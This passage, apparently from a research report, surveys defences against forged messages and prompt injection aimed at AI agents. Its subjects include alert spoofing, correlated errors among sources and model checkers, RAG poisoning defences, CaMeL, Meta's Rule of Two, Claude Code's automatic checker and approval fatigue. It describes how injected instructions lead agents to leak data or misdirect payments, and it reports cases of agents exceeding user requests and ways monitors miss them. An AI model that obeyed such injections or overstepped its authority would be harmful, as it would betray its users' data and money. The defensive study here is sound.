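A signature can show which engineer wrote a ticket, but not whether the fault it describes exists. An agent would need to check that independently, for example by loading the page reported as broken. Phones could also check a warning by comparing the broadcasts from different masts.

### Comparing a mast with its neighbours

In April 2026, Abou Hasna and colleagues proposed a check of this kind alongside their spoofing tests. A genuine warning usually goes out from several masts in the affected area, often belonging to different operators, while a forgery often comes from a single fake base station. The check has four steps:

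1. The phone stores the warning and notes which mast sent it.
2. It listens to the broadcasts of neighbouring masts, including those of other operators where possible.
3. It looks for the same warning in those broadcasts within a short time.
4. If it finds enough matches, it labels the warning verified. Otherwise, it labels the warning unverified.

The phone only listens, so it needs no subscription or connection to any mast. It also needs no keys, which avoids many of the problems with signatures, and operators would not have to change their networks.

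Researchers don't have enough control over how ordinary phones handle alerts, so Abou Hasna and colleagues built the check into a software phone, a program that does a phone's work on a computer with a radio attached. In the laboratory, it labelled a warning verified when the number of matching masts reached a set threshold, and unverified otherwise. They describe the added delay as minimal but don't report its length or any error rates. The test therefore shows that the method can work, but not how often it would mislabel warnings in a real city.

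When no neighbouring mast was in range, the software phone could not complete the check and labelled the warning unverified. A genuine flood warning in a valley with a single mast would therefore get the same label as a forgery. If one warning in 1,000 is a forgery, as in the earlier examples, and 2% of genuine warnings reach phones that can detect only one mast, about 20 of every 21 unverified warnings would be genuine. A third label for warnings the phone could not check would help to distinguish these genuine warnings from forgeries.

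The absence of an alert from neighbouring masts can also be misleading. A neighbouring mast may belong to an operator that has chosen not to send alerts. A phone at the edge of a small warning area may pick up signals from masts outside it.

The check would not have caught the false alerts in Hawaii or Brazil. Real masts broadcast those alerts, so a phone could have found matches and labelled the alerts verified. Agreement between neighbouring masts is good evidence that a warning came through the real network, but not that the threat is real, because the masts all repeat the same message without checking it.

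### How people confirmed the Hawaii alert

Before acting on a warning, people often observe what is happening around them and check with others, which disaster researchers call "social milling". University of Georgia's *Don't panic* describes a survey about the Hawaii alert in which respondents said they had looked to major news outlets and social media to corroborate it. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, the researchers found that most people did not panic and first looked for more information instead of immediately taking shelter. Lee and colleagues, by contrast, described statewide panic.

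The false alarm still did harm. A study of more than a million tweets found that many people stayed afraid and anxious for days after officials corrected the alert, according to UC Irvine's *Tweets show lingering fear after Hawaii’s false missile alert*.

Confirmation was hard to find because the agency had not prepared to provide it. According to MDedge's summary of the FCC's findings, the exercise plans had no process for telling the public that all was clear, and the missile alert checklist had no step for notifying the officer who dealt with the public and the media. People who turned to the news were therefore relying on journalists the agency had no plan to inform.

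Social media spread the correction, but it also repeated the same messages many times. In the University of Georgia survey, 16% of respondents said they had seen and shared a tweet by Tulsi Gabbard, who represented Hawaii in Congress, saying that the alert was an error. In *Social Media Reactions to an Errant Warning of a Ballistic Missile Threat*, Murthy, Krishna and colleagues (2019) identified 127,125 tweets from before and after the official correction. Only 14,530 (11%) were original posts, and the rest were retweets or quotes. Someone who scrolled through dozens of posts might have seen only a few separate sources, some of whom knew only what was on their own phones.

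The Hawaii studies cannot show how dangerous it is to wait for confirmation, because no missile was coming. In a real emergency, the danger depends on how much time is left. If a tornado will arrive in ten minutes and a family needs three to reach the basement, they can spend up to seven minutes checking. After an earthquake warning, it is safer for people to take cover first and check afterwards, because taking cover is easy to undo. An agent that has sent a confidential file to a stranger cannot get it back, so it should check before sending.

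### The arithmetic of two sources

Suppose two sources each support a false message 1% of the time. If their errors are independent, both will support the same false message 1% of 1% of the time, or one time in 10,000.

Sources often share errors, however. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If the sources are wrong with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, the probability that both are wrong is:

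*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) × √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The first part is the overlap that would happen by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from shared causes. If about a fifth of the errors are shared (*ρ* = 0.2), two sources with error rates of 1% are both wrong:

0.01 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.00208

The chance that both sources are wrong is about 0.21%, or 21 times the chance for independent sources. When the first source is wrong, the second is also wrong about 21% of the time, compared with 1% if the sources were independent.

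Requiring two sources to confirm a message also rejects more true messages. If each source independently confirms 90% of true messages, both confirm 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, so the rule rejects 19%. Relying on a single source would reject only 10%. Accepting a message that either source confirms would reject just 1% of true messages, but would let through about 2% of false ones.

The odds formula from the discussion of signed email combines these effects. Confirmation by the first source multiplies the odds that a message is true by 0.9 ÷ 0.01, or 90. Confirmation by an independent second source multiplies them by 90 again. If the sources share a fifth of their errors, the second confirmation multiplies the odds by only about four, so an agent that treated the sources as independent would be far too confident.

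Adding more sources does not remove this problem. If every pair of sources has the same correlation, *k* sources are worth roughly this many independent ones:

*k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

With a correlation of 0.2, five sources are worth about 2.8 independent ones, and even a thousand are worth no more than five.

### Answers drawn from several documents

Many AI systems answer a question by retrieving documents, often from the web, and giving them to a model with the question. Suppose the user asks for the world's highest mountain and one of ten retrieved pages falsely names Mount Fuji. If the model reads all ten pages together, the false page can affect how the model uses the other nine.

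Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, proposed a defence called RobustRAG, which divides the retrieved pages into groups and has the model answer the question separately from each group. One version then counts the keywords in these answers and has the model write a final answer using the most common ones. Each answer counts at most once for any keyword, so a page alone in its group can add only one to the count for "Fuji", however often it repeats the name.

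On one set of questions, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack. For 38% of the questions, Xiang and colleagues could prove that the answer would stay correct whatever an attacker wrote in a limited number of pages. Their main tests assumed few malicious pages, such as one in ten. In tests with actual attacks, RobustRAG reduced the attacks' success rate from more than 90% to about 10%. The method cannot work if malicious pages outnumber the honest, useful ones, and it loses detail when the answer is long.

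Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, tried to fix the loss of detail. Their method also gets a separate answer from each document, but a second model tests every pair of answers for contradictions. Software finds the largest set of documents whose answers do not contradict one another and gives only those documents to the model. If two sets are equally large, it chooses the one whose documents the search engine ranked higher, because attackers usually find it harder to get a page to the top.

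The table shows results for GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, with ten retrieved documents. Each attack put a prompt injection in a single document. The score is the percentage of correct answers for questions, and a mark out of 100 from another model for biographies.

| Task | Attack | No defence | RobustRAG | ReliabilityRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | None | 77 | 71 | 76 |
| Questions | In the top document | 49 | 68 | 70 |
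| Questions | In the tenth document | 64 | 70 | 76 |
| Biographies | None | 81 | 61.2 | 80.1 |
| Biographies | In the top document | 65.6 | 60.4 | 77.9 |
| Biographies | In the tenth document | 9.8 | 61.4 | 79 |

ReliabilityRAG kept nearly all of the model's normal performance, whereas RobustRAG lost about 20 points on biographies even without an attack. But ReliabilityRAG's main mathematical guarantee assumes that the attacker controls at most a fifth of the documents and that the second model rarely misjudges a contradiction.

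*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that compares combinations of documents instead of single ones. It represents each combination as a point in a mathematical space where similar texts lie close together and looks for the tightest cluster that contains more than half of the points. On one dataset with a fifth of the documents poisoned, attacks succeeded 1% of the time and accuracy was 71%.

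Its guarantee requires more than half of the combinations to be free of false documents. Ten documents, taken two at a time, make 45 combinations. Two false documents leave 28 clean combinations (62%), but three leave only 21 (47%), so the guarantee no longer holds. All three methods can therefore withstand a few bad documents, but not an attacker who supplies most of them.

### Ten web pages can be one source

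Counting documents is a poor way to count independent sources because publishers copy from one another. Newspapers reprint agency stories, share articles with other papers under the same owner and reproduce press releases. If the original report is wrong, the copies are almost always wrong too.

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) measured copying in 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019. Software flagged 18.9% as near-copies of an article from another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because many articles that could have matched were not in the sample.

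In another test, four models read reports about invented people, so they could not rely on what they already knew. Phi4, a small model, accepted 21% of the false claims when it saw a single false report and 90% when it saw three identical copies from different outlets. For Llama 3.2, an even smaller model, acceptance rose from 6% to 71%. Telling these two models that the reports were reprints of one story made no significant difference.

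Larger models had different weaknesses. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 93% of the false claims after a single report, so copies of the report could hardly raise that rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected every false claim when told that the reports came from one source, but it rejected the true claims as well. None of these models is among the best of late 2026, so the exact rates may not apply to current agents.

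Repetition can outweigh a better source. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) found that 13 models generally preferred information from a government body to a conflicting claim from a social media user. But when the user's claim appeared twice, they preferred it. When two users' names appeared above a single copy of the claim, the models still favoured the government. Repeating the text thus influenced the models more than attributing it to a second person. Telling the models to ignore repetition reduced the effect but usually did not remove it.

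Removing copies before the model reads them works better. In a simulated news stream, Metales and colleagues showed the model only one report from each detected group of copies. Across four models, the acceptance rate for copied lies fell by 10 to 24 percentage points, while the rate for true claims fell by at most about 4 points on average.

But software that merely counted separate groups did badly, because it counted any copy it missed as a second source. It recognised 92% of lightly edited copies, so the chance of missing at least one of ten was 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57%. It recognised none of the copies that an AI model had reworded. A test that compared names and numbers instead of wording caught most of the reworded copies, but only 17% of real articles that journalists had based on the same source. Metales and colleagues had no solution for outlets that agree to publish the same lie without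 copying one another.

An agent can also discount sources too much. Two reporters from the same newspaper who interview different witnesses to a fire both add information. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, tested this with artificial cases where they could calculate the correct probability exactly. Each case had two sources with three reports each, and each report was right 65% of the time. If the errors in one source's reports were independent, three reports that agreed provided as much evidence as three independent reports. With an error correlation of 0.3, they provided as much as 1.7 independent reports, and if they were always wrong together, they provided only as much as one.

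A common remedy is to tell the model to count each source only once. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed this instruction in all 744 cases where the reports were independent, and their probability estimates got worse, and were typically off by about 21 percentage points. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, also became less accurate in those cases, but it became more accurate when the reports from each source were always right or wrong together. How much to discount repeated reports depends on how the sources got their information, which a web page often does not reveal.

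### A second model as a checker

Developers often use one model to check another. The check provides independent evidence only if the models make different mistakes, but many models learn from similar text and by similar methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often gave the same wrong answer, and more accurate models did so more often. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions both got wrong.

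Choosing a checker from another company may not help much, and the checker's own accuracy can matter more. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of models using two methods of reading their internal activity. With one, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

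Larger panels have the same problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, so by the formula for *k* sources, the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, and when they were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time. The answer counted as correct was the majority view of 100 people, so some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements about ambiguous sentences.

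On mathematics problems, which have clearer answers, Chen (2026) found in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that 67 models all failed on the same problem 5.2% of the time. A system that picks one of their answers, by vote or any other method, therefore cannot be right more than 94.8% of the time. This figure comes from only 17 problems, so it is uncertain.

Some shared errors can be detected even when nobody knows the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues asked models to judge pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72." If two models accept both claims, they must share an error, since the claims can't both be true. But if both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers are consistent and the error goes undetected.

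These studies concern ordinary mistakes, but an attacker can cause shared errors on purpose. A checker that reads the same malicious email as the agent may also follow the instructions in it. In tests by Guo and colleagues, attacks still succeeded about three-fifths as often with a second copy of the model as a checker as without one.

*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that three agents using the same documents or tool may provide much less independent information than their number suggests. A more independent check would get the disputed fact from another source, for example by reading the bank's own record of a payment instead of asking another model whether an email about the payment looks genuine.

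### Why agreement cannot authorise a command

Corroboration can support a factual claim. If ten people visit a museum and separately report that it closes at five, the claim is more likely to be true than if only one had reported it. But if ten web pages contain instructions for AI agents to forward their users' emails to a certain address, an agent has no more reason to obey than if only one page did. The people who wrote the pages have no authority over the users' emails, however many of them agree.

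The methods for combining documents do not remove this difficulty. ReliabilityRAG resisted prompt injections in its tests because they produced answers that contradicted those from other documents. Shen and colleagues assume that a targeted attack will cause such a contradiction. But an instruction to forward an email contains no claim about the height of Mount Everest, so comparing answers to that question would give no reason to reject it. Tan and colleagues state that they designed PRA-RAG mainly to counter false content rather than prompt injection.

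An agent can still learn from instructions it has no duty to follow. Suppose a user asks for help with a broken router, and the agent finds instructions to reset it in several independent repair guides. Their agreement is evidence that a reset often fixes this fault. But the agent still needs the user's permission to reset the router, because the user may be in the middle of a video call or may have wanted only advice.

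Phone warnings are easier to check in this respect. "Take shelter now" is worded as a command, but people act on the claim behind it, that danger is coming. If the claim is true, taking shelter makes sense even if the warning came from a neighbour with no official authority.

False facts can also misdirect an agent that obeys only its user. Suppose the user asks it to pay a builder's invoice, and a forged email says that the builder has a new bank account. Even if the email contains no instruction, the agent will send the money to the attacker if it believes the claim. The agent needs both the user's permission to pay and good evidence that the account belongs to the builder.

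### Asking the user by a separate route

The user is the best source on what they want. If an email appears to ask for something new, such as sending a file to an unfamiliar address, the agent can stop and ask the user. The user's answer settles whether the action is authorised, which further web searches cannot do.

The question must reach the user by a route that the email's author does not control. If the agent writes the question, an injected instruction may affect the wording, and the user may approve something that sounds harmless. It is safer for ordinary software to show the exact action, including the file name and the recipient's full address, and to accept an answer only from the user. A reply in the same email thread would be weak evidence, because someone who had taken over the account could write it.

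The user may not know whether a factual claim is true. In the invoice example, the user can confirm that they owe the builder money but may not know whether the builder's bank account has changed. They could check by calling the builder on a number they had before the email arrived. A number given in the email might connect them to the attacker, who would confirm the new account.

This kind of check takes minutes or hours, which is reasonable for a large payment but not for every calendar entry. If the agent asks too often, the user may also start approving requests without reading them.

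## Limiting what an untrusted message can make an agent do

Checking signatures, consulting independent sources and asking the user will all let some false messages through. Developers can reduce the harm by limiting what any message can cause, as a working territorial limit would have done in Brazil. An agent's limits have to hold even when an injected instruction has fooled the model.

### A compiler that overwrote the billing records

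*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could use a compiler, a program that turns code into a form the computer can run, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics in a file in a system directory, so it had permission to write to any file there.

The billing records were in the same directory. One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler had permission to write there, so the operating system let it overwrite the records.

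The operating system had identified the compiler correctly, so a better identity check would not have helped. Hardy explains that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own permission and the customer's, and no way to indicate which one it was using. Engineers added a command for choosing between the two, but some programs needed more than two.

Hardy preferred a method called capabilities. A capability is a token that both identifies a file and gives its holder the right to use it. Customers would hand the compiler a capability for their output file instead of its name. A customer who had no capability for the billing file could not direct the compiler to it, even if they knew its name.

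An agent that reads strangers' emails while using its user's permissions is in a similar position, as Copilot was in the EchoLeak attack. The compiler's programmers knew which output was for the customer, but a language model processes the user's request and the stranger's email together. Something outside the model therefore has to separate them.

### CaMeL fixes the plan before anyone reads the email

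Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, provides such a separation. It builds on the programmer Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to divide an agent's work between two models. The model with tools never reads outside text, which goes instead to a model without tools.

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. CaMeL handles the request in five steps:

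1. The planning model receives the user's request, but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches the email, gets Bob's address from it and sends the reminder to that address.
2. Ordinary software runs the program. It fetches the email and stores it as a variable, which the planning model can refer to by name but cannot read.
3. The reading model, which has no tools, extracts Bob's address. It has to return something in the form of an email address.
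4. The software labels the address with its source. Because the address came from an untrusted email, it is untrusted too.
5. Before sending the reminder, the software checks its rule for sending email. If the user's settings list the address as trusted, the reminder goes out. If not, the software can ask the user.

Suppose the email also contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The reading model might try to obey, but it has no tool for sending email, and the program has no step that forwards anything. The attacker could still get the reading model to return the attacker's address, so the reminder would go there. Debenedetti and colleagues identified this weakness in Willison's original proposal and added the labels and rules in steps 4 and 5 to address it.

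The protection can work even if neither model recognises an attack, but it depends on correct labels and suitable rules, which somebody has to write and maintain. The rule also cannot distinguish Bob's real new address from an attacker's, so the user gets the same question about both.

Labels can also protect secrets. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that CaMeL records where each value came from and who may read it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes how such labels combine. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, a summary of both may go only to Bob and Carol.

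CaMeL checks tool calls one at a time, so it may detect a forbidden step only after most of the program has run. Nikolaou and colleagues added a check of the whole program before it starts. For example, a company might require approval before an agent disconnects a computer from its network. If the program has no approval step, the software rejects it and sends the reason to the planning model, which can then revise the program. The check simplifies the program to make it easier to analyse, so it may reject some safe programs.

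### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

*AgentDojo* is the usual test for such defences because it measures both how well an agent resists attacks and how well it does ordinary work. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in its original evaluation, with comparable task performance. Later tests confirmed the security result but found larger losses in usefulness.

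In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) divided AgentDojo's tasks among several cooperating agents and attacked each of five models 949 times. The table shows how many attacks succeeded.

| Model | Without CaMeL | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
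| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% |

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without help, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks might succeed. Flash Lite's low rate may partly reflect limited ability, since it completed only about 28% of the ordinary tasks.

The few attacks that got past CaMeL all passed from one agent to another. Each agent treated a request from the agent above it as coming from its user, even when that request contained text from a website or database. No attacks succeeded after Peters-Gill and colleagues changed the system so that agents pass outside text to each other through a separate channel that the planning models cannot read.

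They measured how much CaMeL reduced usefulness on a different set of tasks, about managing industrial equipment. The success rate fell by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures happened because the planning model had to write its program before seeing any results. An ordinary agent that finds an unexpected gap in the data can search again, but CaMeL can only follow paths already in its program.

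Those tests left out the rules in step 5, which reduce task completion further. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL three times on each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. With the rules on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed the task in only 18 of the 48 attack-free runs, about half as many as with the rules off. The rules were strict enough to make many of the tasks impossible.

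*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a test of CaMeL on the whole of AgentDojo. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw, a competing system, completed 59. SecureClaw's developers had to adapt CaMeL to run the test and had an interest in the outcome, but their result for CaMeL is close to that of Garby and colleagues.

Kolluri and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, say such defences reduce task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%, but they consider the usual comparison unfair. It counts a task as failed when a rule blocks a step, although a real agent could ask the user to approve that step. It also lets the undefended agent act without approval, although many real products ask before any risky action. By this reasoning, labels can reduce the number of approvals a user has to give, because the agent only has to ask when an action breaks a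 rule.

In their tests, simple labels cut the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of tasks completed. They also built an agent that took the rules into account when planning, which cut approvals by a factor of up to 1.9 compared with an earlier agent with labels. One improvement let the user approve a source instead of each action. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can read it once and approve the whole list.

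CaMeL also costs more to run. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, the median AgentDojo task required 2.82 times as much input text and 2.73 times as much output text with CaMeL as with no defence.

For a model as resistant as GPT-5.5, a developer would accept these drawbacks without any measurable improvement on this test. The rules may still be worthwhile for an agent that can move money, because they also cover attacks that nobody has tested. They would make less sense for an agent that only summarises newsletters.

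### What an attacker can still change

CaMeL does not check whether the text it reads is true. If a user asks what day a meeting is on and a forged email gives the wrong day, the agent will give the wrong answer without breaking any rule.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that emails the user's schedule to their boss. Once the assistant's plan is fixed, an instruction injected into a calendar entry cannot add another recipient, but it can change the email's contents. The altered email might ask the boss to approve something, and the request would appear to come from the user.

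Attacks are harder to prevent when the user wants the agent to follow instructions in a document. When Garby and colleagues attacked an agent they had built with labels, the attack succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill by following instructions in a text file, whose contents the attacker had replaced. CaMeL failed the same task in its original evaluation, and Debenedetti and colleagues treated the case as outside what it was designed to prevent. Software can block or allow all payments based on a file, but it cannot tell a genuine bill from a fraudulent one using labels alone. To do that, the agent would need to check the bill against an independent source.

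The planning model itself can also give untrusted text too much authority. When a user asked CaMeL to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, the planning model wrote a program that could carry out whatever the file said, using any of the available tools. Two attacks succeeded this way with the rules off. A request to "do what this ticket says" is similar, since fixing the plan in advance gives little protection if the plan is to follow whatever instructions the ticket contains.

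Some plans also contain choices that depend on outside text. When the user asks the agent to accept an invitation only if the event is online, whoever wrote the invitation can determine whether the agent accepts or declines, but cannot make it do anything else. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies CaMeL's approach to agents that operate a computer. It limits how the planning model can use the reading model and adds redundant checks to the reading.

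Mistakes in the software can also weaken the guarantee. Garby and colleagues found two gaps in how CaMeL tracks secrets. They designed a small programming language for agents and wrote computer-checked proofs that its labels do not have such gaps. But the language lets a program mark untrusted data as trusted, because some tasks are impossible otherwise. Both successful attacks on their agent depended on this exception.

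### Simpler designs and Meta's Rule of Two

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs that follow the same principle as CaMeL: untrusted text that an agent has read must not be able to trigger a consequential action. The table shows what an attacker can still do under each design.

| Design | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Almost nothing through tool outputs, but the agent can do only what is on the list |
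| Plan, then execute | The model chooses its tool calls before reading outside text | Change what goes into those calls, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get the wrong answer for the attacker's own document |
| Two models | One model plans and uses tools, and the other reads outside text | Change the text that the reading model returns |
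| Code, then execute | The model writes a program before reading outside text, as in CaMeL | Change the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's message before the model writes its final answer | Influence the first action, if the user's message contains an injected instruction |

For example, an agent using map-reduce might look for this month's invoices and send them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can cause the model to label it an invoice, but it cannot make the agent search for passwords. The RobustRAG method for answering questions also relies on reading documents separately.

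How much usefulness an agent loses depends on its job. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect an email assistant to lose little, because strangers' emails should rarely determine which actions it takes. They expect an agent that analyses a database to lose more, because it can no longer use the results of one query to decide whether it needs another. These are their judgements about ten example applications, not measurements.

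Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is simpler to apply. It lists three properties that an agent may have:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent should have at most two of these in any one session. If it needs all three, it should have supervision, such as a person who approves its actions.

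An email assistant naturally has all three properties. Meta suggests letting it read email only from trusted senders, removing its access to private data, or letting it send email only if the recipient is trusted or a person has checked the draft. Copilot had all three in the EchoLeak attack: it processed a stranger's email, could read company data and had a route by which the data could leave.

With the Rule of Two, developers can see where the danger is without labeling every piece of data. It is cruder than CaMeL, which can let an agent keep all three properties as long as no action breaks a rule. Meta acknowledges that an agent that follows the Rule of Two may still give its user false information, and that the protection can fail if the user confirms a warning without thinking.

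### What developers use in 2026

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) advises companies not to let untrusted content authorise consequential actions by itself. It gives the example of an agent that processes invoices and finds that a subscription it uses for the work is about to expire. The agent has access to the payment system, and the supplier and amount are permitted. But renewing the subscription means entering into a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do, so the renewal should need separate approval.

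The guide also recommends temporary credentials that work only for the current task. A coding agent, for example, might be able to propose a change to a program but not deploy it. An injected instruction could then waste the agent's time or lead to a harmful proposal without affecting the company's customers.

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, sorts actions by risk. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three levels:

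- The agent can read and search files without a check.
- It can also edit files inside the user's project without a check, because programmers can usually review and undo those edits.
- A second model checks other actions, such as running commands or contacting outside services, and blocks those that seem dangerous or go beyond what the user asked for.

The checking model sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the tool outputs, so an instruction injected into a web page cannot reach it directly. In Anthropic's tests, the checking model wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone too far, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

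Unlike CaMeL, this arrangement lets the agent change its plan as it works, so the agent should remain more useful. But the arrangement relies on a model's judgement and cannot guarantee that the agent will never take a forbidden action. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes.

In August 2026, Anthropic made this automatic check the default for most of its individual and team customers. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a test by an outside company, Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 attacks succeeded against any of three Claude models with the check on. With neither the check nor approval prompts, the average success rate was 0.09%, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves. The attacks were designed for an older Claude model, and attacks designed for the tested models might succeed more often.

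### People who approve by habit

Many of these designs ask a person when the software cannot decide. That works only if people read the request and understand it.

Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone does not show carelessness. Anthropic therefore had a research company recruit 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what the study was measuring. Once per session, the software replaced an ordinary prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command.

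Only 13.6% of the testers rejected the dangerous commands, while the automatic check blocked 89% of them. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after they had seen 50 or more prompts.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users, so they may have been less careful. Anthropic also had an interest in showing that its product did better. Even so, the gap is large. Adding the human reviewers to the automatic check would hardly have helped, because the check blocked 937 of the dangerous commands and the reviewers caught only six that it had missed.

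*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) also found problems with approvals. It examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and the way users reviewed actions contributed to 105. In 80 reports, actions had gone through on automatic approval, which some users choose to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt did not give the user enough information. For instance, it might name a program without showing which files the program would change.

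In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when short of time. An agent that treats repeated approvals as a sign of growing trust may therefore be learning from approvals its user gave out of tiredness.

This problem is older than agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites earlier studies in which few people read or understood the permission screens shown when they installed an app. Agents add another difficulty, because an action may not itself contain the information needed to judge it. A request to email a report may look harmless unless the user knows that the agent has just added confidential figures to it.

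Asking the user fewer and better questions should help. Some products ask the user to approve a whole plan instead of every step, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. They may reject many plans because they want the work done differently rather than because they see a danger, but they do seem to read them. A plan that the user approves before the agent reads outside text also fits CaMeL's approach, although the user still cannot see what an attacker might later put into it.

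### When should an agent obey?

An agent should obey an instruction in a tool output only if *p*, the probability that the instruction is genuine, is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*), the same threshold as for phone alerts. Here *F* is the harm from obeying a false instruction and *M* is the harm from ignoring a genuine one. The table adds two milder actions to the earlier confidential-file example, with invented figures for the harm.

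| Instruction found in a tool output | *F* compared with *M* | Obey if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| Send a confidential file to a new address | 99 times as large | 99% |
| Edit a project file that the user can easily restore | Equal | 50% |
| Open the next page of a public manual | One-ninth as large | 10% |

Suppose each of these instructions is 90% likely to be genuine. The agent should open the page and edit the file, but should not send the confidential file. If *M* is 1 and *F* is 99, the expected loss is 0.1 × 99 = 9.9 from sending it and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 from ignoring the instruction.

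The phone's default of accepting doubtful messages is therefore wrong for most irreversible actions. The user can send the file later, but cannot get it back from a stranger. For harmless reading, the agent can behave much more like the phone. If a web page points to another public document for the answer, opening that document wastes a few seconds at worst.

An irreversible action does not always have a high threshold, because *M* can also be large. For example, an agent that runs a chemical plant might be right to shut down a reactor and ruin a batch after a warning that is probably false, if ignoring a true one could lead to an explosion.

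Limits on an agent's authority reduce *F*. If the agent can only draft the email with the confidential file, and the user has to send it, obeying a false instruction may do no more harm than ignoring a genuine one, which would lower the threshold from 99% to 50%. A signature from an approved sender instead raises *p*. A developer can use either method, or both, to make it reasonable for the agent to act.

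The draft is safe only if the user checks it before sending, and the same is true of an approval prompt. Suppose answering a prompt costs the user 0.05 in time and attention. If the user always decides correctly, asking about the confidential file costs only 0.05, which is much less than the 0.9 for ignoring the instruction. But if the user catches only 13.6% of false instructions, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, the expected cost of asking is:

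0.05 + 0.1 × 0.864 × 99 ≈ 8.6

Asking this user leads to more than nine times the expected loss of ignoring the instruction. Asking would become the better choice only if the user caught about 91% of false instructions. For the most damaging actions, it may therefore be safer to omit the approval button and require the user to perform them personally.

The best setting for an automatic check depends on how common dangerous actions are. Anthropic's checking model works in two stages. The first stage alone missed 6.6% of the 52 real actions that went too far and wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. With both stages, the model missed 17% and wrongly blocked 0.4%. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a wrongful block, the second stage is worth having only when fewer than about one action in 130 is dangerous. A rate that low is plausible for everyday coding, but perhaps not for an agent that constantly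 reads messages from people who want to trick it.

Reading can also cause harm. OpenAI points out that companies cannot always undo the disclosure of sensitive data, even when the agent has changed nothing. Opening a web page sends a request to whoever runs the site, and an agent that holds private data could include some of it in the address. Meta therefore suggests that a travel assistant should open only addresses that come from trusted sources, not ones it has put together itself. Alternatively, an agent can search the web before it has seen anything private, then lose its outside connection for the rest of the session when it opens the company's files.
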